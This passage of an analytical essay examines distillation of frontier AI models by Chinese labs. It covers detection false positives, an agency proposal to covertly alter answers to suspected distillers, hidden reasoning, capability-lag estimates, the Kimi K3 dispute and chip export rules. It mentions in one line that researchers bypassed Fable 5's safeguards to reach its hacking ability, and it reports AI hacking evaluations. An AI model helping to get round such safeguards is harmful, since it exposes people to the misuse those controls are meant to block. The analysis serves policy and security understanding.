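Anthropic's classifier wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of cases, according to 许, who doesn't specify whether that means requests or customers. If it means requests, the share of customers affected could be much higher. A programmer who sends 300 requests a day would have up to a 26% chance of at least one wrongful block that day, assuming the errors are independent. In practice the errors probably fall mostly on people whose work resembles distillation, such as a teacher who asks for hundreds of worked solutions.

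A second check helps a great deal if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it also caught 95% of distillers and wrongly confirmed only 1% of the honest customers flagged by the first check, about 18,000 distillers and 200 honest customers would still be flagged. Providers should run a second check before banning anyone. Wrongly blocking a request is less serious than wrongly banning a customer, as long as the customer can see the block and so can rephrase the request or complain.

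### Altering answers in secret

Customers flagged by mistake would have no such remedy if providers followed one recommendation in the September advisory. NSA, CISA and FBI advise providers to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect malicious distillation, so that the distiller gains less from them. The Next Web reports that providers would tell legitimate researchers about the changes but not the suspects, and objects that ordinary customers flagged by mistake would get worse answers with no way of knowing.

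In the example above, almost 20,000 customers would wrongly get altered answers. One might be a programmer who copies a subtly wrong formula into a hospital's dosing software. Telling legitimate researchers about the altered answers wouldn't protect this programmer, because the detector has mistaken them for a distiller. Many reseller accounts also carry requests from unrelated customers, who would get the altered answers.

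The benefit looks small. In Jiang's experiment, wrong answers to 30% of prompts hardly affected the student's performance in mathematics or programming. Chinese labs that already check for countermeasures would also be more likely than a typical customer to notice the changes. If the advice means changing correct answers, providers should ignore it. Rewriting only the visible reasoning and leaving the answer correct would be easier to defend, though customers would still be reading reasoning that the provider had deliberately made less instructive.

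Anthropic has used hidden interventions for a related purpose. Willison (2026) quotes its announcement that Claude Fable 5 would become less effective, without telling the user, when people tried to use it to develop competing models. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. But it distinguished these safeguards from its measures against distillation, which users could see. The company with the most detailed public defences against distillation had therefore chosen visible measures, the opposite of what the agencies later recommended.

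### What users and researchers lose

Hidden reasoning has drawbacks even when every detector works perfectly. Customers pay for reasoning tokens they can't read, so they can't check what they bought. Preserved thinking also creates work for honest developers whose software shortens long conversations or changes the available tools partway through. They can let the service drop the earlier reasoning instead, but Anthropic warns that this can greatly increase the number of tokens they pay for.

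Researchers who study how models reason lose more. If a model passes a safety test, the evidence that it recognised the test might be a single sentence in a long trace. Hartman and colleagues warn that summaries can introduce false statements and hide important logical steps. Altered traces may be worse for this research than missing ones, because a researcher who receives no reasoning at least knows that it is missing.

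A provider could give vetted researchers the full reasoning traces through a separate channel. Any of these researchers could leak the traces, but a few hundred known people are much easier to supervise than millions of customers. If providers are going to keep their models' reasoning hidden, that risk seems worth taking.

### Conversations bought from other customers

Most access controls fail when a trailing developer buys saved conversations with the model from someone else. The seller may be a real company that used the model for its own work, at a normal pace, from a permitted country. No classifier can recognise distillation in this traffic, because the seller was not distilling when it sent the requests.

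Limits on what the provider shows still work when customers sell a model's outputs, because customers can't sell reasoning they never saw. An encrypted copy of the reasoning is of little use to a buyer if it works only in the seller's account. The buyer still gets the answers, any summaries and the records of what the model did. For coding agents, those records can be valuable in themselves.

A watermark would also stay in the text when it was passed on. If the provider used a different secret key for each large customer, it could use a mark found in a rival's model to identify whose conversations had leaked. But a rival that bought conversations from many customers would have only a little text with each key, and Xu and colleagues' experiments with mixed data suggest that each mark would then be hard to detect.

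## Whether followers caught up, and what happened when access was cut

If distillation undoes a leader's restraint, followers should stay close to the frontier while they can distil the leaders' models and fall behind when they can't. Nobody has run a clean test of this, but events in 2026 are a rough one. Anthropic restricted its strongest model shortly before a Chinese lab released an impressive one, and by autumn American companies and the US government had made both model outputs and chips harder to get.

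### How far behind the followers are

Researchers usually measure how far a follower is behind in months. They take the follower's score on a set of tests, find the first leading model to score as high, and count the time between the two releases. Most researchers compare open-weight models with closed ones, which is nearly the same as comparing Chinese models with American ones, because the best open-weight models are Chinese.

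To combine many tests into one score, testers borrow a method from exam design called item response theory. It gives each model an ability $a$ and each task a difficulty $d$. On the scale that UK AISI / CAISI used for hacking skills, 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, so the probability $P$ of solving it follows

$$\frac{P}{1-P} = 10^{(a-d)/400}.$$

A model with an even chance on some task would solve it 91% of the time if it gained 400 points.

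The Epoch Capabilities Index works similarly, on its own scale. Epoch AI found in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind on this index. Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2026 at four months, or 8 points.

The gap in points doesn't match the gap in months well. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Similarly, Z.AI's GLM-5.1 scored 149.9 in April 2026, level with GPT-5's 150.0 from the previous August. The data therefore support a lag of eight months as easily as one of four. The scores also have wide margins of error. The range for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, which includes both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, though much of that uncertainty probably affects all the models alike.

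The choice of tests matters even more. CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts the same model only 2.2 months behind on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. CAISI matched GLM-5.2, released in June, with GPT-5.2, which was six months older. On the Artificial Analysis index, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older.

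A likely reason is that developers can practise for public tests. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4 to 6 months on the public ones but 8 to 10 months on those with private questions. This can happen without cheating, because a lab that sees a weak score on a well-known test may buy more training data of that kind.

yaroslavvb estimated that the gap on the Artificial Analysis index shrank from almost ten months in December 2024, when DeepSeek's V3 matched Claude 3 Opus, to roughly 2 to 3.5 months for more recent models.

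In cybersecurity the gap is longer. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at hacking, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

| Measured by | Ability | Date | Gap |
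|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | October 2025 | 3 months |
| CAISI | General (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | April 2026 | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | General | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | General (GLM-5.2) | June 2026 | 6 months |
| yaroslavvb | General (GLM-5.2) | June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| AISI | Hacking (GLM-5.2) | June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking (GLM-5.3) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

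Chinese labs have therefore stayed within months of the frontier without drawing level. The true gap is probably nearer the long end of these estimates, because private tests are harder to prepare for. It is unclear whether the gap is shrinking, because the figures come from different tests and the series that repeat the same measurement show different trends. The gap narrowed on AISI's tests and the Artificial Analysis index, but widened by a month on Epoch AI's general index.

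### Why a small gap doesn't show copying

A US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The size of the gap doesn't show which account is right, since a follower that copies nothing can also stay a few months behind.

Lambert sides with the insiders in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026). He thinks the largest single cause is that Z.AI probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic test theirs for months. The gap that outsiders measure is

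$$\text{public gap} = \text{development gap} - \text{leader's release delay} + \text{follower's release delay}.$$

When a leading lab tests its models for longer before release, a follower can appear to be catching up even if it isn't. Suppose an American lab finishes a model six months before a Chinese lab finishes an equally good one. If the American lab tests its model for three months and the Chinese lab tests for a week, the releases are a little over three months apart. If the American lab tests for five months instead, the gap between releases falls to just over one month, although the Chinese lab has learned nothing new. Longer testing also delays distillation, because outsiders can't query a model while it is being tested.

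Lambert's other explanations are more ordinary. Z.AI's share price depends on public benchmark scores, so the company has good reason to work on them. Its flagship models have handled only text, which lets it concentrate on fewer skills. American data companies sell practice environments to Chinese labs, possibly the same ones American labs use. And Z.AI, which has close ties to Tsinghua University, is very good at training models.

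GLM-5.3 is some evidence for this. Z.AI built it on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and extended the later training with "more environments, more diverse tasks, and more compute". Lambert argues that nobody can simply distil an environment or the infrastructure to run thousands of them. He is right about the infrastructure, but a closed model can write practice tasks and grade the attempts, and Anthropic has reported that followers used Claude for both. Lambert also mentions that Chinese labs could use simple methods to extract hidden reasoning at scale, and wonders why American labs hadn't blocked these methods sooner.

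If followers mostly copied the leaders' models, they should be furthest behind in skills that the leaders refuse to sell, such as advanced hacking. The longer gap in cybersecurity fits this prediction. But Epoch AI also tested how well models reason about photographs of IKEA furniture during assembly, and open-weight models were about seven months behind there too, although no provider blocks questions about furniture. Chinese labs may instead be behind in these areas because they put most of their effort into coding agents and general chat, where the demand is.

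The insiders' account is therefore more convincing than the official's, though the insiders don't say how large a factor distillation is. Moonshot's Kimi K3 became the most disputed example.

### Mythos, Fable 5 and Kimi K3

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, and restricted access to it. In June it introduced Mythos 5, also restricted, and Claude Fable 5 for everyone else. Android Authority describes Fable as a locked-down version of Mythos, designed to block malicious use.

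According to Fortune (2026), Amazon researchers soon found a way to bypass Fable's safeguards and access its hacking ability, and the US government put export controls on both models. The order required Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using them, including those living in the US. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users.

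| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 7 | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public |
| June 12 | US export controls take effect; Anthropic suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| June 30 | The government lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns |
| July 16 | Moonshot releases Kimi K3 |
| July 22 | The White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Fable |
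| July 23 | UK AISI and CAISI publish their tests of K3's hacking skills |

The June 9 date comes from Tech Jack Solutions (2026), which adds that Anthropic disputed the government's reasons for the order.

Moonshot's K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as its K2 models. In blind comparisons on the rating site Arena, developers preferred K3's front-end code, which produces the part of a website that users see, to that of every leading American model, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). K3 also tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's broader text ranking. Fortune reported that analysts hadn't expected a Chinese model as powerful as Fable until early 2027.

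Six days later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3. He described an internal platform that switched quickly between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. He also said Moonshot had used servers with GB300s, an advanced Nvidia chip, that it had either bought or accessed through Thailand. As Johnson notes, Kratsios gave no details of how the government knew that Moonshot had distilled Fable.

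Moonshot didn't answer Johnson's request for comment before publication. In a statement on its website that doesn't address the accusation, the company wrote that K3 still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall but consistently beat the other models it had tested.

### What a few weeks of Fable could have taught K3

The public could use Fable 5 for about 18 days before K3 came out, three in June and fifteen in July. If Moonshot needed the last week to train on Fable 5's answers and test the result, it had about 11 days to collect them.

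At the average rate of Alibaba's spring campaign, 640,000 exchanges a day, Moonshot would have gathered 7 million exchanges in eleven days. If each contained 2,500 new tokens, the total would be about 18 billion tokens, nearly as much as the fine-tuning data for Olmo 3. Faster collection is possible. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Anthropic later attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of almost 3 million a day.

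Moonshot could also have started within a day of the release, as Anthropic reported that MiniMax had done with an earlier model. Internazionale reports that Anthropic also alleges Moonshot and DeepSeek passed live customer conversations through Claude and trained on the replies. If so, Moonshot would only have needed to send those questions to a newer model. The practice would also have given it realistic questions for free, while compromising the privacy of customers whose messages sometimes contained sensitive information.

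There would also have been time for fine-tuning. DeepSeek's figures for V3 imply that the computing for its post-training would have taken less than three hours on its main cluster. K3 is about four times as large as V3, and Moonshot may have used far more data, but a few days would probably have been enough for one round of imitation.

However, most of K3's strengths must predate Fable. DeepSeek needed almost two months to pretrain V3, so Moonshot almost certainly began pretraining K3 well before June 9. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) attributes the model's performance to unconventional design choices, including a more efficient way of handling long texts called Kimi Delta Attention. A developer can't copy a design like that from Claude's answers. At most, Fable could have improved the last stage of K3's training, such as by providing examples of how to organise a long coding task.

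Older Claude models are more plausible teachers for K3 than Fable. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* that Anthropic counted 3.4 million exchanges by Moonshot in February and raised the figure to more than 23 million in September. Constantin adds that OpenAI accused users linked to Moonshot of trying to extract its models' reasoning. Months of answers from Claude Opus could have shaped far more of K3's training than 11 days of Fable.

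Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, gives some support to the narrower charge. It describes only one case of misuse involving a Fable or Mythos-class model, and that case was illicit distillation. So somebody probably did distil Fable or Mythos, but a campaign that began after mid-July couldn't have contributed to the version of K3 that impressed people at launch.

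Outside analysts doubted that copying explained K3's performance. Lambert questioned the timing. Anastasios Angelopoulos, Arena's chief executive, told The Information that K3 challenged the perception that Chinese open-weight models advance simply by distillation. A model can't beat Fable at front-end coding by imitating Fable alone. But Arena's votes measure which result people prefer, and the early experiments with ChatGPT's answers showed that a polished style can easily win such votes.

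Kratsios's remark about chips also weakens his main charge, because the more computing power Moonshot had, the less distillation is needed to explain K3's strength. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive for K3's development.

### Did K3 match the model Anthropic withheld?

Fortune called K3 a "Mythos-level model". That may be fair for its coding and general knowledge, but the evidence is clearly against it for hacking, the ability that made Anthropic restrict Mythos.

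A full attack on "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated corporate network, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) summarises the results from April, when Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack. The figures for the other models, except Claude Opus 4.6, come from UK AISI / CAISI.

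| Model | Released or announced | Average steps completed | Full attacks in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | Not given |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 3 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 11 | Not given |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 17 | 1 |
| Most capable US models in July | | 28.5 | 6 to 7 |

K3 performed about as well as Opus 4.6, a model Anthropic had released five months earlier. We can turn this into a rough value for frontier leakage, the share of a restraint's intended effect that followers undo. Taking Opus 4.6 as the level before the restraint and Mythos Preview as the level withheld, K3 had covered

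$$\Lambda = \frac{17-16}{22-16} \approx 17\%$$

of the difference 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. With so few attempts, one extra step could be luck, so the true share might be zero. The steps also differ in difficulty, and the April and July tests may have allowed different amounts of computing. Still, K3 was far from undoing the decision to withhold Mythos.

ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. K3 scored 32.2%, while the leading American models scored 76.2% with their filters switched off. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* says this gap supports the accusation of distillation, because Claude's filters would have kept such skills out of any copied answers.

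The argument has a weakness, because K3 would show the same pattern if Moonshot had copied nothing and never trained its model to write exploits. Z.AI's experience a month later makes this alternative explanation more believable.

Z.AI presented GLM-5.3 in August. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company deliberately added practice environments that rewarded the model for finding security flaws. GLM-5.3 scored more than twice GLM-5.2's 24% on ExploitBench, a gain Z.AI hadn't intended. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Chinese labs were pressing ahead with such training while some American labs slowed releases over security risks.

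In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could take Firefox security fixes from the browser's public code and turn them into working attacks before users received the update. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 and needed only one click by the victim.

The dangerous ability began to reach an open-weight model within about four months of Mythos Preview's announcement, but apparently through Z.AI's own reinforcement learning. Filters that keep Claude from writing exploits for distillers don't protect against this. GLM-5.3 also hadn't fully caught up. If Epoch AI's lag of six to seven months is measured from GLM-5.3's release in August, the model was at the level of closed models from early 2026, before Mythos Preview. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking skills.

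Z.AI also showed some restraint, giving GLM-5.3 to selected security partners first and planning to publish the weights only after further safety checks. Leading labs do much the same, though Z.AI's delay was short. Lambert praised parts of the approach but thought it would barely matter once the weights were public.

The June suspension is weaker evidence. Nobody outside Anthropic could lawfully distil Fable for 19 days, and Moonshot still released K3 two weeks after Fable returned. But the suspension was short and removed only one teacher model, and followers could still learn from Claude Opus and OpenAI's models. A longer and broader loss of access began in the autumn.

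### When both answers and chips got scarcer

On November 26, 2026, Reuters reported that two Chinese labs were struggling to keep to their schedules. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, that month, but now hoped to finish it by the end of the year (Reuters, carried by The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). One person familiar with the matter said better safeguards against distillation were partly responsible.

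A person familiar with Moonshot said that the safeguards had slowed its work too. According to Constantin, it had begun distilling models from Google and Meta because those from OpenAI and Anthropic had become harder to copy. Anthropic had warned of this substitution in October, when it urged other providers to adopt similar defences. The switch suggests that the defences worked well enough to make Moonshot look elsewhere, and that one or two careful providers can't protect all frontier models.

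The other pressure was a US Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19. Chinese labs had been renting Nvidia chips in other countries, which let them use the chips without importing them. The rule requires suppliers to have an export licence to send American chips to a foreign data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to Chinese companies. Cornelißen gives the limit as about 750 H100 chips, or 330 of the newer B200s.

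A short calculation shows how tight that is. Training time is roughly

$$t = \frac{C}{n \times s \times u},$$

where $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations, $n$ the number of chips, $s$ the peak speed of each and $u$ the share of that speed achieved in practice. An H100 manages about $10^{15}$ operations a second at its peak. If a lab achieves 40% of this, 750 chips perform $3 \times 10^{17}$ operations a second. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train Kimi K2.5, which would take seven months on such a cluster. GPT-5, for which Epoch AI's more speculative estimate is $6.6 \times 10^{25}$, would take seven years.

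A lab can still do plenty of fine-tuning below the limit, but it can't pretrain a frontier model at a competitive speed. Cornelißen describes the limit as applying to each data centre, so a lab could perhaps spread its work over several. That would suit reinforcement learning, where machines in different places can generate attempts independently. Pretraining is much harder to divide, because the chips have to exchange results constantly.

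Moonshot is especially exposed because it trains on rented chips abroad. It usually leaves about six months between major releases, and it expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all overseas computing. That would delay Kimi K4 from early 2027 to mid-2027. Moonshot was trying to rent more capacity in Europe and planned to approach Chinese chipmakers. Z.AI is less exposed because it has partly switched on its own data centre, which runs on Chinese chips.

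### Separating the two causes

The news reports mention safeguards and chips together, but they attach them to different delays.

| Delay | Length | Has it happened? | Cause given by the sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.5, from November to the end of 2026 | At least a month | The November target has passed | Partly safeguards against distillation |
| GLM-5.5, from the end of 2026 to early 2027 or later | One to three months, or more | Forecast | The computing rule |
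| Kimi K4, from early to mid-2027 | Six months or more | Forecast, if Moonshot loses all overseas computing | The computing rule |

The rule can't explain much of the first delay. To release a model of 3 trillion parameters in November, Z.AI would have needed to finish most of its training before the rule took effect on the 19th. Some data centres may have turned Chinese customers away in anticipation, but Z.AI depends on these data centres less than Moonshot does. The defences came early enough that they could have contributed to the delay. Anthropic began introducing its stricter checks at the end of August and reported in October that they had sharply reduced how much reasoning distillers could collect.

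Other things could have delayed GLM-5.5. It is about four times as large as GLM-5.4, the 750-billion-parameter model that Z.AI released on November 23 to fill the gap, and a jump of that size often brings problems. Training on unfamiliar Chinese chips might cause more. The source said only that safeguards were part of the reason, so they may account for only a few weeks of the delay. However, in the simple model of catching up, halving the speed of distillation at a late stage also delays a follower by only about six weeks.

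The evidence for even this much is thin. Constantin, Cornelißen and The Business Times all rely on the same Reuters interviews, with some additions from The Information, so the three articles don't confirm one another. The sources are unnamed, and in each company's case a single person blamed the safeguards. People close to a lab may prefer to blame American measures for a missed deadline, particularly at Z.AI, whose investors follow its releases closely. But an insider who says that losing access to Claude slowed the work is also admitting that the lab depended on it, which Chinese labs have little reason to make up.

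If the sources are right, distillation matters more to Chinese progress than those who call it negligible think, but it is not the main cause that some officials say it is. Z.AI lost much of its access to American models' reasoning but expected to finish its largest model only about a month late, and it released GLM-5.4 in the meantime. A chip shortage would cause the largest reported delay, Moonshot's extra six months.

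Epoch AI's October estimate for hacking cannot show whether followers have fallen further behind since Anthropic introduced its stricter checks. The estimate is based on GLM-5.3, which Z.AI presented in August, before those checks began.

The next releases should help separate the causes. If Z.AI, with its own chips, gets back on schedule while the safeguards hold, losing access to American models' answers can't have mattered much. If Moonshot finds enough computing power in Europe and Kimi K4 is still late, the safeguards become a more likely explanation, unless Google's and Meta's models prove to be good substitutes. If K4 is late because Moonshot can't rent enough chips, we will learn almost nothing about distillation from its release date.
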